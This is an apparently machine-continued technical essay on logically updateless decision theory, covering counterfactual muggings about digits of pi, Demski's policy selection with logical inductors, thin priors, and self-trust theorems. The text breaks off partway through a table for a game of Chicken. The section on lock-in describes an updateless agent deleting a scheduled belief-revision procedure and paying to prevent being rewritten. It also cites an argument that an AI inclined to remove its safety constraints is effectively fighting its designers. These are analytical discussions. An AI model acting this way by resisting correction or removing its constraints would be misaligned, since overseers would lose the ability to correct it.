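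The 2013 workshop notes suggest a more precise meaning for the weight. A logical prior might distribute weight over sets of axioms that may be inconsistent, such as PA together with "the billionth digit of pi is even". If the digit is odd, that set is inconsistent, but nobody with limited computing power can find the contradiction. On this reading, giving weight to a world in which the digit is even means giving weight to axioms that the agent's designers could not yet show to be inconsistent.

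The coin is also more like the digit than it seems. Nesov asks readers to assume that his coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all possible worlds, yet he presents the same dilemma. A comment on the 2012 essay describes an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who hasn't solved the problem is uncertain about the fact and the mathematics in the same way, so it is hard to see why she should honour a bargain about one but not the other.

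Even when the game uses a coin, the agent has to make a second mathematically impossible supposition. To compare policies, it has to suppose that its own program does something other than what it does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as changing the output of the decision algorithm wherever it runs, including inside a predictor. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that the proponents of a closely related theory do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, which they themselves identify as the main open question. With the digit game's early forecast, the agent no longer has to imagine a different pi, but it still has to ask what the forecast would have been if its program had been different.

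Dai also asked how far this reasoning should go, and whether an agent should keep to a deal it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. Under the updateless rule, the answer depends on the original prior and the stakes. An agent whose prior gives "1 + 1 = 3" probability 0 never pays for the sake of a reward in that case. But the threshold C/(R + C) shrinks as the reward grows, and for the paperclip agent it is only about 1 in 10^10. Suppose an agent's computable original prior gives one chance in a million to 7 × 13 being 92. A predictor asks the agent for $1 because the product is 91, and would have paid it $2 million if the product had been 92. The updateless agent pays, because its expected gain under that prior is about $1.

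An agent could avoid such deals by learning its multiplication tables before it fixes its prior, but each fact it learns first also rules out some deals that would have looked good earlier. Others would go further and have the agent update on every calculation while staying updateless about observations. That agent misses out on the $4.50 in the digit game, unless it hears of the game early enough to commit to paying or to write a program that will pay.

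## Choosing a policy before the mathematics has been done

An updateless agent wins the $4.50 in the digit game by choosing its policy before it knows the digit. It also wants the policy to use whatever mathematics it learns later, for example when someone offers it an ordinary bet on the digit. An agent can easily choose early and still use what it learns later if it learns only from observations. If it will see whether a coin lands heads and whether it rains, it can write a table with four rows, put an act in each, and later find the right row. In the usual models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start, so its later self never understands the table better than the early self that wrote it.

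Garrabrant argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) that this arrangement fails for mathematics, because the later agent is cleverer than the early one. The early agent can write a row for "the digit is odd", but it can't write one for every theorem its later self will prove, or decide how to respond to each. Its policy has to be a program that does the later calculations and then outputs an act, so the early agent gives control to a program it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to cases in which a limited agent tries to direct a more powerful one, usually a person directing an AI.

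The early agent needs aims simple enough to act on, and the later agent has to keep serving them after becoming far more capable. If their aims diverge, the early agent has a reason to restrict the later one's choices.

An agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite its own program ends up in much the same position as a logically updateless agent, even without a special rule, because each day the weaker version chooses the program that the stronger version will run. This makes logical updatelessness look less exotic, but predicting the later agent's behaviour still requires knowing which program a limited reasoner would pick.

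### Choosing by an early day's prices

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a precise version of this idea for agents that use a logical inductor. Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor up to day n before it acts. It first pauses at a much earlier day f(n), such as log n, and uses that day's prices to pick the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and outputs an act. The agent then runs the inductor to day n and does what the policy prescribes.

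With logarithms to base 2, an agent that acts on day 1,024 chooses its policy on day 10. Suppose that it will face two offers about the same digit. One is the digit game, with its $10 reward and $1 payment. The other is an ordinary $1 bet on the digit's parity at even odds. On day 10, "even" costs 50 cents, and by day 1,024 the inductor will know the digit. Three of the policies it could choose have these expected gains:

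| Policy | Digit game | Ordinary bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the day-1,024 prices for both offers | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Use the day-10 prices for both offers | $4.50 | $0 | $4.50 |
| Pay in the game, use the day-1,024 prices for the bet | $4.50 | $1 | $5.50 |

The third policy is best, and the agent can find it on day 10 if that day's prices already reflect that later prices will be more accurate. Logical inductors learn to trust their later prices over their current ones, but nothing guarantees that they have learned this by day 10.

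Demski's method makes the delegation problem a little easier. In the cases people have studied, the good policies are mostly short programs that rely on later prices for the difficult reasoning. One such program just compares the expected payoffs of the available acts. The early agent can understand a program like that, although it can't foresee the prices the program will use. The agent has to decide when to rely on those prices and when to ignore them.

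The agent also needs evidence about policies it wouldn't normally choose, so it occasionally picks one at random. It decides when to do this using sentences that the early market can't predict. It must also lengthen its list of policies slowly. When the list is long and the estimates are rough, the policy with the highest estimate is probably one the market has overrated. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can make money by betting against the policies at the top, which corrects the estimates. Demski expects some rate of growth to work but doesn't calculate one.

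The early market may be unable to trade on problem n itself, because the number n can be too long to write in its sentences. It therefore estimates how each policy would do on an unspecified problem whose early day is f(n), which in the example means any problem from 1,024 to 2,047. The chosen policy can still respond to the actual problem, because it runs later.

### Too early and too late

Suppose the deductive process proves on day 1,000 that the digit is odd, and the inductor's price for "even" immediately drops to 0. An agent that chooses its policy on day 10 will pay the dollar. An agent that chooses on day 1,000 will refuse, since paying now has an expected loss of $1. An agent that chooses in between may also refuse. For example, if traders have found a rough method by day 700 that lowers the price of "even" to 5 cents, an agent choosing that day will refuse because the price is below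 the threshold of 1/11, or about 9 cents.

The agent may have to choose its policy long before anyone knows the digit. In the version of the game with an early forecast, suppose the predictor writes down his probability p on day 100. An agent that chooses its policy on day 500 still gives "even" a probability of one half, but it has had time to calculate p. Its choice can no longer change p, so it does best to keep the dollar when the digit is odd. The predictor can foresee this on day 100, so he sets p close to 0. To win the reward, the agent has to choose its policy early enough for the predictor to take it into account.

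Demski discusses the same requirement for the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. A predictor puts, say, $1 million in a closed box if he expects the agent to take only that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. The agent has more computing time than the predictor, so by the time it acts, it can calculate what he did. If it decides then, it takes both boxes, because the contents are settled. The predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty. If the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to work out the choice, its best policy is to take only the closed box, and it gets $1 million.

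But on day 10 the agent knows very little. Only the first ten traders are active by then, and "even" may still have the default price of a sentence that nobody trades. If that default is 0 for both "even" and "odd", paying and refusing both have an expected gain of 0, so the agent has no reason to pay. If it is 50 cents, the agent pays. So whether the agent pays a dollar on day 1,024 can depend on a default that the designer chose for convenience.

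Demski returned to this difficulty in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). An agent with poor early beliefs could choose the policy of thinking longer and then choosing again. An earlier proposal, UDT 2, similarly lets the agent decide how long to think before it commits to a program. This works only if the early beliefs at least reflect how poor they are, which logical induction doesn't guarantee.

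The designer therefore has to choose the function f. Suppose the inductor's prices become sensible on day 1,000. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent starts choosing sensible policies on day 1 million. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it starts on day 2^1000, or about day 10^301. In return, the logarithm lets the agent collect in more games. On day 1 million, an agent using the logarithm pays in games about any digit that takes more than about 20 days to calculate, while an agent using the square root pays only if the digit takes more than 1,000 days.

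Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that wants to win games about easier digits has to take wilder possibilities seriously. He objects that the method gives no guidance about f, and for that reason he calls it "just a dirty trick".

Several readers of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* looked for a way around the choice. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding then what to do about them. Demski replied that the earliest beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested using the prices of an even earlier day, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the prices of day f(n). Martín Soto answered that more layers give more protection against learning too much, but the decisions then depend on very early prices and can be silly. He added that nobody can know exactly which information to ignore without having thought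 about all of it or having been lucky with the prior.

Soto's argument seems right against any rule meant to work from every starting point, but a rule could still do well on the games an agent is likely to meet. Demski hoped to find one by looking at which facts people intuitively think an agent should be updateless about. An agent that ignores too much may let beings that don't exist control what it does, and one that learns too much misses chances to cooperate.

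The axioms matter as well as the day on which the agent chooses its policy. In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's program and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers, but would rather plant them than never exist. If it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, it will plant them. But if the creator includes facts about the agent among the axioms, the agent can infer from the start that it exists, and even a very early day may be too late.

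### A problem that an early choice doesn't solve

Choosing a policy early doesn't help with the troll bridge problem. In Demski's version for this kind of agent, the agent gets 5 for staying away and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses during one of its random trials, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

The Löbian argument still holds, because an agent whose early prices reflect a proof that crossing gives 0 will cross only in random trials. A small f delays when the agent takes account of the argument, but the agent eventually does so if f keeps growing.

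Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears, this trader would lose its money immediately. He expected the same result for ordinary inductors but hadn't checked it.

### Universal inductors and the digits of pi

The agent has to stop at an early day because its inductor learns mathematics just by running. The designer could avoid this with a belief state that the agent could keep refining without learning the digit. Garrabrant hoped that the inductors he introduced in *Universal Inductors* would make such agents easier to design.

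A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings, one for each day. The probabilities these distributions give to sentences of the form "the nth bit is 1", and to combinations of such sentences, must form a logical inductor whose deductive process never outputs anything.

Unlike an ordinary inductor's early prices, these probabilities obey the rules of probability on every day, so one can condition them on theorems at any stage. Before conditioning, they seem to contain no information about arithmetic, which makes them look like a good basis for choosing a policy.

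An early attempt to build an agent on this basis gave it two parts. One part proves theorems. The other chooses a policy, which assigns an act to each list of theorems the first part might produce. For each policy, the second part calculates the average payoff over the bit strings in which the agent chooses that policy, using the unconditioned probabilities. The agent adopts the policy with the highest average and applies it to the theorems the first part has proved.

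This fails in a logical counterfactual mugging, because a universal inductor can predict the digits of pi without any knowledge of arithmetic. A short program prints all the digits of pi, while a string that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it needs a longer description, which has to include the departure. Universal inductors assign more probability to strings with shorter descriptions. Once the bits have matched a long stretch of pi, a powerful inductor therefore assigns a high probability to their continuing to match. If describing a departure takes ten extra bits, the departure is roughly a thousandth as probable as no departure, far below the 1/11 that the agent needs in order to pay.

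The attempt confused uncertainty about which theory the bits follow with uncertainty about what a particular computation will return. A logical counterfactual mugging requires the second kind. Withholding the axioms from a universal inductor preserves only the first, because a trader can calculate pi without accepting any axioms.

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes how running time alone changes an inductor's probabilities. If we condition a universal inductor on just enough of PA to define pi, then on day 10 its probability that the 10^100th binary digit is 0 will be around one half. On day 10^100 that probability will be close to 0 or 1, because the traders have calculated the digit in the meantime, even though the inductor is still conditioned on the same axioms. After that, the inductor has no sensible answer to what it would have believed if the calculation had come out the other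 way.

Benson-Tilsen thinks of this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the agent knows the digit, it gives weight to both possible values and will accept a loss in one case for a larger gain in the other. Afterwards it gives one case no weight, so it makes different trade-offs. This gives the earlier agent a reason to stop the later one from deciding.

A "thin" prior, in Benson-Tilsen's sense, would avoid the conflict. The agent could calculate it more and more precisely without learning any further mathematical facts. The prior would still have to reflect the consequences of different policies, including policies that depend on long calculations. Facts that are in the prior from the start don't make the agent unstable, because it never changes its mind about them.

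Demski's policy selection uses what Benson-Tilsen calls a small prior, a finite set of beliefs that the agent calculates once and then uses to decide which calculations to run. An agent with a small prior doesn't come into conflict with itself, but the reason is rather trivial, since all one can say about its behaviour is that it does whatever looked best at one moment. Benson-Tilsen would like to be able to say more, but would also accept a small prior that its designers understood well enough. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski reported that nobody had found anything like a thin prior. Benson-Tilsen suspects that mathematics alone may not determine what a good thin prior is, because what would happen if a calculation came out differently may be partly a matter of judgement.

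### When a predictor changes the digit

Some people doubt that logical updatelessness is a sensible goal, because they doubt that it makes sense to ask what a powerful inductor would do if a digit of pi were different. Suppose that a predictor pays an agent $2 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1, provided that the agent would pay the predictor $1 if it were 0. The agent acts on the prices of an inductor that has run long enough to determine the digit.

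If the digit is 1, the agent can adopt the policy of paying at almost no expected cost, since it is nearly sure that nobody will really ask it for the dollar. It reasons that if it ever sees a 0, it must be inside the predictor's hypothetical. With this policy it collects $2. If the digit is 0, the agent refuses and loses nothing. It does better than the updateless agent, which pays a dollar when the digit is 0.

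One reader objected that the agent in a logical counterfactual mugging isn't supposed to be able to calculate the digit in advance. This is true of an agent that chooses its policy early, but the example still shows how hard it is for a predictor to find out what a well-informed agent would do if the digit were different.

To find out, the predictor has to make the agent believe in the false digit, and an inductor's traders may calculate the true one in many ways. Some use well-known algorithms, and others use ones nobody has discovered yet. Some work on encrypted numbers, estimate the digit by random sampling, or check their own calculations and report an error if a bit changes. A group of traders could even store digits of pi in the price of a sentence that few others trade. If the predictor changes one of these calculations, he has to change whatever depends on it, and so on, until he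 has changed all of mathematics.

Suppose the predictor changes only the calculations he recognises. Let the true digit be 1, and take two agents whose inductors both know this. Most of the money in the first inductor belongs to traders whose methods the predictor doesn't recognise, so in his counterfactual this inductor still gives a high probability to 1. Its agent thinks that paying costs almost nothing, and pays. The second inductor's wealthy traders use ordinary algorithms, which the predictor successfully changes, so its agent believes the digit is 0 and refuses. In reality the first agent gets $2 and the second gets nothing.

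The two agents' payoffs differ only because of how they think, which makes this game a poor test of a decision theory. Some conclude that logical updatelessness is about influencing the predictor's computation and has nothing to do with caring about impossible worlds. This explains how an agent can earn the reward when the digit is 1. It doesn't explain why an agent that knows the digit is 0 should pay, because nothing the predictor computes will bring that agent any money. To justify paying, one still has to give weight to the case in which the digit is 1, as the agent did before it learned the digit.

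As another reader pointed out, the objection about false digits does not apply to the game with the early forecast, because the predictor in that game falsifies nothing. So the entanglement of mathematics counts against predictors who alter an agent's program, but does not affect the case for choosing a policy early.

### Looking at a clue first

Choosing a policy early isn't always better, even in a counterfactual mugging. Suppose the first of two bits is a clue, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second bit matches it 75% of the time. The predictor pays $2 if the second bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. The agent may look at the clue before choosing a policy.

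An agent that chooses without looking, and always pays, expects

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50.

An agent that looks first will pay only if the clue is 1. In that case it expects 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. If the clue is 0, paying has an expected value of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25, so the agent refuses and gets nothing. Overall it expects 0.5 × 1.25 = $0.625, which is more than $0.50.

This assumes that when the predictor imagines the second bit as 0, he leaves the clue as it was. He could also set the clue to 0 to match. Then an agent that pays only on a clue of 1 never gets the reward, since in the what-if it always sees a 0 and refuses. It still pays a dollar when the clue is 1 and the second bit is really 0, which happens an eighth of the time, so it expects −$0.125. Alternatively, he could draw a new clue that is 0 with a probability of 75%. The agent then gets the reward in a quarter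 of the cases where the second bit is 1, and expects

0.5 × 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 = $0.125.

An agent that always pays expects $0.50 whatever the predictor does with the clue.

More generally, if the predictor holds some fact fixed in his what-if, an agent that learns this fact before choosing a policy can't do worse on average, because it can still choose the policy it would have chosen without looking. So it should learn everything the predictor holds fixed and choose its policy before it learns anything else. The standard proof assumes ordinary probabilities, but a logical inductor's early prices need not be ordinary probabilities, so the rule is only a plausible guess for logical inductors.

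The rule also helps decide when to choose a policy. Suppose that the second bit is a distant binary digit of pi, that the clue is the result of a quick but unreliable calculation, and that the predictor makes his forecast on day 100. If the agent and the predictor both learn the clue on day 50, his forecast of what the agent would do if the digit were 0 takes the actual clue into account. The clue stays fixed, so the agent should look at it and then choose its policy before day 100. If the clue arrives only on day 500, his forecast has to average over both values it might take. This has the same effect as drawing a new clue, and an agent that bases its decision to pay on the clue expects $0.125 instead of the $0.50 it could have expected.

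Against this predictor, then, the agent should decide whether to pay using only what the predictor knew when he made his forecast. Other predictors may make their forecasts on day 20 or day 5,000, so no single day is right for all of them. An agent choosing on day 10 could adopt a policy of responding to each predictor using the prices from the day of his forecast. Whether the day-10 prices rank that policy first depends on the ten traders active by then.

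## Whether later reflection can revise the choice

An agent that chooses its policy on day 10 may choose badly. By day 1,024 its beliefs are much better, and it can see what was wrong with the old ones. But according to a short argument, an updateless agent will revise its choice only if its original prior already favoured doing so.

### The lock-in argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

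1. The agent treats a change to itself, such as rewriting its program or replacing its prior, as one more act, and judges it by the rule it uses for all its acts.
2. That rule ranks policies by their expected payoff under the original prior.
3. Whatever the agent has learned or calculated since then can determine which part of its policy applies, but it doesn't change the weights in the ranking.
4. So the agent makes a change only if a policy that includes making it, in just this situation, already ranked first under the original prior.

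The second and third premises only define an updateless agent, so anyone who wants to keep the agent updateless and avoid the conclusion has to reject the first. Suppose the agent has a separate procedure that replaces its prior with its current beliefs once a year. Its other acts, including whether to delete the procedure, still follow the original prior. An agent that starts with even odds on the parity of a digit expects $4.50 from the digit game if it will pay when asked. If the yearly revision comes after it has calculated the digit, the revised agent will refuse to pay, and the predictor will foresee this. The agent therefore deletes the procedure if it can. Demski similarly argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it.

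The argument allows some revision. An agent that made an arithmetical mistake in ranking its policies can correct it, because the corrected ranking still uses the original prior. If two policies tie for first place, the agent can switch between them. Ties are common in situations to which the original prior gave probability 0. Those situations add nothing to a policy's expected payoff, so every act in them is equally good unless a predictor elsewhere responds to what the agent would do there. A policy of revision, such as "adopt your current beliefs as your new prior on day 1,000", can also rank highest under the original prior, and the agent will then carry it out.

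### Being unable to change and having no reason to

The argument leaves the agent able to change. When the predictor asks for the dollar, the agent can keep it, and it may be able to edit its own program as easily as any other file. Unlike the automaton in Schwarz's objection, the updateless agent makes a decision each time, though it always reaches the same answer.

Removing an obstacle can free an agent that the obstacle keeps from changing, but it does nothing for an agent that sees no reason to change. Facts may not persuade such an agent either, since it may already accept all of them. It can agree that its original prior was badly wrong about the digits of pi and still rank its policies by that prior. It may even spend money to stay as it is.

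### Two priors that begin almost alike

Suppose the agent plays a series of games, each about a digit of a certain kind. As before, the agent gets $10 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid $1 had it been odd. In each game, the predictor makes his forecast after everyone has seen the earlier digits but before anyone can calculate the new one.

The fixed-rate prior says that each digit is even with probability 0.05, whatever the others are. The mixed prior gives this claim a probability of 0.99 and gives the remaining 0.01 to the claim that each digit is even with probability one half. Under the mixed prior, the probability that the first digit is even is

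0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0545.

Both priors are below the threshold of 1/11, so both agents refuse to pay in the first game.

Suppose that ten of the first twenty digits are even. The chance of this exact sequence is 0.5^20 if half of all digits are even, and 0.05^10 × 0.95^10 if one in twenty is. The first figure is about 16.3 million times the second. The mixed prior gave "half" odds of 1 to 99, so conditioning on the twenty digits raises those odds to about 165,000 to 1.

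An updateless agent with the mixed prior doesn't replace its prior with these odds, but its policy can respond to the record. At the start, it can compare three policies for the twenty-first game:

| Policy for the twenty-first game | Expected gain under the mixed prior |
|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 |
| Pay | −$0.40 |
| Pay if at least six of the first twenty digits were even | about $0.04 |

Waiting for the record is the best policy, although the agent is 99% sure at the start that it will never pay under it. After ten even digits, the agent is committed to paying, so if it then calculates the twenty-first digit and finds that it is odd, it still hands over the dollar. It lets the earlier digits affect whether it pays, but not the digit the game is about.

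Under the fixed-rate prior, the earlier digits give no evidence about the next one. Any policy that pays in a given game loses 45 cents on average in that game, whatever the earlier digits were, so the agent always refuses. It remembers the same twenty digits but regards them as a fluke with a chance of about 1 in 90 million. If half of all digits are even, the agent with the mixed prior will gain about $450 over the next hundred games, while the agent with the fixed-rate prior will gain nothing. If someone offered to rewrite the fixed-rate agent to pay in those games, it would expect to lose $45 from the change and would pay up to that amount to prevent it.

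This works even if the mixed prior is far from right. If the prior had given "half" a probability of only 1 in 100 million, the best policy under it would still be to pay after ten even digits out of twenty. At a probability of 10^−100, about 280 digits split equally between even and odd would be enough, but at a probability of 0, no record would be.

Updatelessness is not the only source of the problem, since an ordinary Bayesian who started from the fixed-rate prior would also give the twenty-first digit a probability of 0.05 after any record. But a logical inductor has some protection against bad early beliefs. If the digits look random to efficient traders, its prices for them approach 50 cents however it started, and an agent that acts on the latest prices benefits from this. An updateless agent whose early prices resemble the fixed-rate prior will keep refusing even after its prices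 rise to 50 cents.

### When the policy should use the record

The agent with the mixed prior gains by using the record because the predictor also takes the record into account. Similarly, reading a clue first is worthwhile if the predictor holds the clue fixed.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, find the same for practice flips of a coin whose bias the agent doesn't know. The agent should use the flips if the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after those flips. If the predictor's forecast averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw, at least at the stakes used in the paper.

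The general rule comes from splitting the expected payoff into branches, one for each thing the agent might observe. If φ says that the agent will act in a certain way in branch o₁, then

E(u | φ) = the sum over all branches o of P(o | φ) × E(u | φ and o).

Suppose φ has almost no effect on the payoffs in the other branches or on the probability of any branch. Then only the payoff in o₁ matters to the choice, and the agent does what an updating agent would do there. Demski and colleagues summarise this as "UDT behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to". But the agent judges those reasons by its original prior, and a poor prior may give it bad reasons not to update or lead it to miss good ones.

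### Yudkowsky's objection and Soto's answer

Soto, who worked with Demski on logically updateless agents, has described such agents as scared to learn more than their prior contains, because they might lose a strategic advantage by learning. Yudkowsky objected that this isn't what updatelessness means. He argued that an updateless agent responds to new information the way its past self would have wanted it to in that situation. Such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, because the information can't turn it against its past self or its counterfactual selves. It could lose by learning something only if another agent went out of its way to punish it for learning it.

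Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn anything, and conceded that his picture of a frightened agent may have been an unfair caricature. His concern was how much the agent's later actions should depend on what it learns. Heavy dependence lets the agent respond well to new information but in some situations lets others exploit it, while very little dependence makes it hard to exploit but often leads it to act foolishly. Soto argued that no rule for making this tradeoff is right regardless of the agent's beliefs, so the choice has to depend on its original prior, and agents with different priors will choose differently.

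The two priors illustrate his point. The agent with the fixed-rate prior never refuses to learn. It calculates all twenty digits, stores them, and would use them at once if quizzed on them. It also does just what its past self would have wanted, as Yudkowsky requires, but its past self wanted the stored digits to make no difference to whether it pays.

One reader suggested that the agent could learn everything and, in the worst case, do whatever its ignorant self would have done, so that information could never hurt it. Soto replied that the agent still needs a way to decide when to do this. If that decision uses the new information, a predictor can respond to it, and the agent loses its advantage. If it doesn't, the agent is still deciding from its original prior. He said an updateless agent can adopt a strategy of updating but can't later change its mind about which updating strategy is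 best.

Soto accepts that it helps for a prior to allow for the possibility of being wrong, as the mixed prior does, but thinks that every prior runs out of alternatives long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever. The mixed prior runs out quickly. If the digits strictly alternate between even and odd, the agent settles on "half" and pays in every game, which costs it a dollar for every odd digit. An agent whose prior included alternation would have learned to refuse in only those games and still collect $10 in the others.

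Yudkowsky seems right about what an updateless agent is, and Soto seems right about its implications. Soto agrees that updatelessness is the way to get the highest expected payoff under a given prior, but he doubts that maximizing that payoff is a good account of rational choice when the prior leaves most of the world undescribed.

### Deferring to later beliefs

A logical inductor's early beliefs may contain a remedy, because they come to include trust in its later ones. On day n, an inductor has a probability for a sentence conditional on giving that sentence a probability above 70% on some chosen later day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for an efficiently listable sequence of sentences and large enough n, this conditional probability is at least about 70%, even if the unconditional probability on day n is low. An early self that trusts its later probabilities in this way might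 let them guide its actions, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* relies on this kind of deference.

Deference can rescue an agent whose early prices look pessimistic. Say that on day 10 "even" costs 5 cents, and that the agent expects the price on day 500 to be 50 cents with probability 1/10 and close to 0 otherwise. Nobody will have calculated the digit by day 500, but many similar digits will be known. A policy of always paying has an expected gain of −$0.45. A policy of paying only if the day-500 price is above the threshold has an expected gain of

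0.1 × (0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1) = $0.45,

provided that the predictor makes his forecast after day 500 and takes that day's price into account. So the agent waits, and its day-10 pessimism does no harm.

The remedy works only if the early self thinks its later prices might differ from its present ones. If the day-10 prices resemble the fixed-rate prior, the agent is certain that "even" will cost 5 cents until someone calculates the digit. It therefore sees no point in waiting for its later self, even if it trusts that self completely.

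Trust can also fail when a sentence is about the later belief itself. Let φ say that the price of φ on day 1,000 will be below 50 cents. If the inductor learns on day 10 that the price will be exactly 50 cents, it should give φ a probability near 0 instead of matching the later price, because φ is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues accommodate such cases by stating their theorem with a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one. If the inductor learns only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it still trusts that price and gives φ a probability of about one half.

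Predictors cause a more serious failure, in which the later belief is perfectly accurate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that can take $5 or $10 and knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. In the essay, the agent and the predictor have separate logical inductors, and each round uses a new random bit, so the predictor has no pattern to learn.

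Suppose the reward is $100. An agent that lets its acts follow its later beliefs will find out the bit and take the $10 either way. The predictor expects this, so the agent ends up with $10. An agent whose policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 expects

0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × ($10 + $100) = $57.50.

The early self can trust its later self completely about the bit and still lose $47.50 by letting it act on what it knows. Self-trust guarantees only that the later self will be right about the facts, and a predictor might be rewarding the agent for what it would have done if the facts had been different. The early self therefore has to work out, using only its early beliefs, which facts a predictor might do this with. If those beliefs are wrong about predictors, the later self will know better but will still follow the policy the early self chose.

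### What agents that endorse themselves have in common

If an updateless agent sees no reason to change, it passes a test that many other agents fail. *Understanding Trust* studies this test in general. One agent trusts another if, given the chance to make any of a particular set of modifications to the other, it would choose not to. The two may be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an earlier agent with those properties trusts a later agent with them.

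Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that follows the updateless rule described so far, choosing a whole policy at once by its original prior. Some of its possible acts modify the agent, as when a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron. For every policy that includes such acts, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any modification. Under that policy, the robot only pretends to solder, then chooses to do what the new wiring would have made it do. The main assumption, called policy fairness, is that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. The two policies therefore have the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers the one that modifies it.

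The proof takes a few lines, and Demski and colleagues find the result "not very satisfying". A single calculation determines everything the agent will do, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed that a good theorem should cover cases where the earlier self can't predict what the later self will do.

An older version of Wei Dai's rule comes closer to this. An agent following it chooses one act at a time, still by the original prior, and is uncertain what it will do in other situations. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in but doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses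 red in the other round, it will press red in this one. It would do better to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

One can rule out such traps by assumption. If each act in any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good when judged individually, the agent never strictly prefers an act that modifies it. Demski and colleagues criticise their own theorem because the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

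Their third theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. Suppose that today it could rewire itself so that it will accept a certain offer tomorrow. The proof compares expected payoffs in four steps:

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire, given that the agent will accept the offer tomorrow anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of acts, one for today and one for tomorrow, in which today's act modifies nothing.
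3. The best pair is worth no more than today's best act, given that tomorrow's act will be whatever the search for the best pair selects.
4. The agent is certain that its rule will select that act tomorrow, so the extra condition adds nothing, and today's best act without any rewiring is at least as good as rewiring.

The agent only has to know how it will decide tomorrow, not what it will do. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes the response to just one observation and can't trigger further modifications.

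The third step needs the strongest assumption, that the agent values the outcome of tomorrow's search at least as highly as any pair of acts it can name today. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An unrefereed follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent undervalue the search by some amount and finds that the error carries over to the conclusion without growing. It then uses the learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues to argue that such errors average out to zero over many rounds. That argument requires the agent to actually receive rewards repeatedly, so it does not cover rewards for what the agent would have done.

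### Why self-endorsement is no evidence for a prior

The expected payoffs in these theorems are all calculated under the agent's own prior, which need not be accurate. Fairness also depends on what the agent believes about the world. The agents with the fixed-rate and mixed priors therefore both meet the conditions of the first theorem and endorse themselves, as long as neither thinks the world punishes it for how it is built. The same is true of an agent whose prior assigns 99.9% probability to PA being inconsistent.

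An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two likelihoods sets how far the odds move. Ten even digits in twenty were 16.3 million times more likely if half of all digits are even, so they moved the odds by that factor. An updateless agent endorses itself whether its prior is good or bad, so finding that it does leaves the odds unchanged. The agent therefore learns nothing about whether its prior was good by using that same prior to judge it.

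Self-endorsement can test decision rules. *Seeking Collaborators* calls a design "no good" in some sense if an agent with that design would choose to turn itself into something else, and reports that this rules out most existing decision theories. But passing the test doesn't determine which prior to combine a rule with.

Demski and colleagues say that this is a problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. They call such an agent's prior "terrible" and its early judgements about which commitments to make basically arbitrary. They would like the agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is an advantage, but they have a conjecture rather than a theorem for this case. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a version of the updateless rule that they consider not very good.

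One difficulty is saying what such an agent observes when it thinks. Eisenstat proposed treating each day's full list of prices as an observation. He modified an inductor so that, given that tomorrow's list is Q, today's probability for any sentence is its price in Q. The earlier agent therefore defers to its later prices, and each day's change in prices is an ordinary Bayesian update.

The early self also needs probabilities for the lists it might see tomorrow, and Eisenstat's conditions don't fully determine them. The conditions even allow the early self to be certain each day that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. An updateless agent with this prior would defer to its later beliefs in every situation, but it would have chosen its policy on the assumption that those beliefs never change.

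## Commitments between agents with different original priors

The predictors' original priors did not matter in the digit games. When two updateless agents meet, each has chosen its policy based on its own early beliefs about the other, and both agents' beliefs can be wrong.

The game of Chicken shows how harmful this can be. Two agents, Red and Blue, drive towards each other. Each can dare (drive straight on) or yield (swerve). The table gives Red's payoff first.

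| | Blue yields | Blue dares |
|---|---|---|
| Red yields | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
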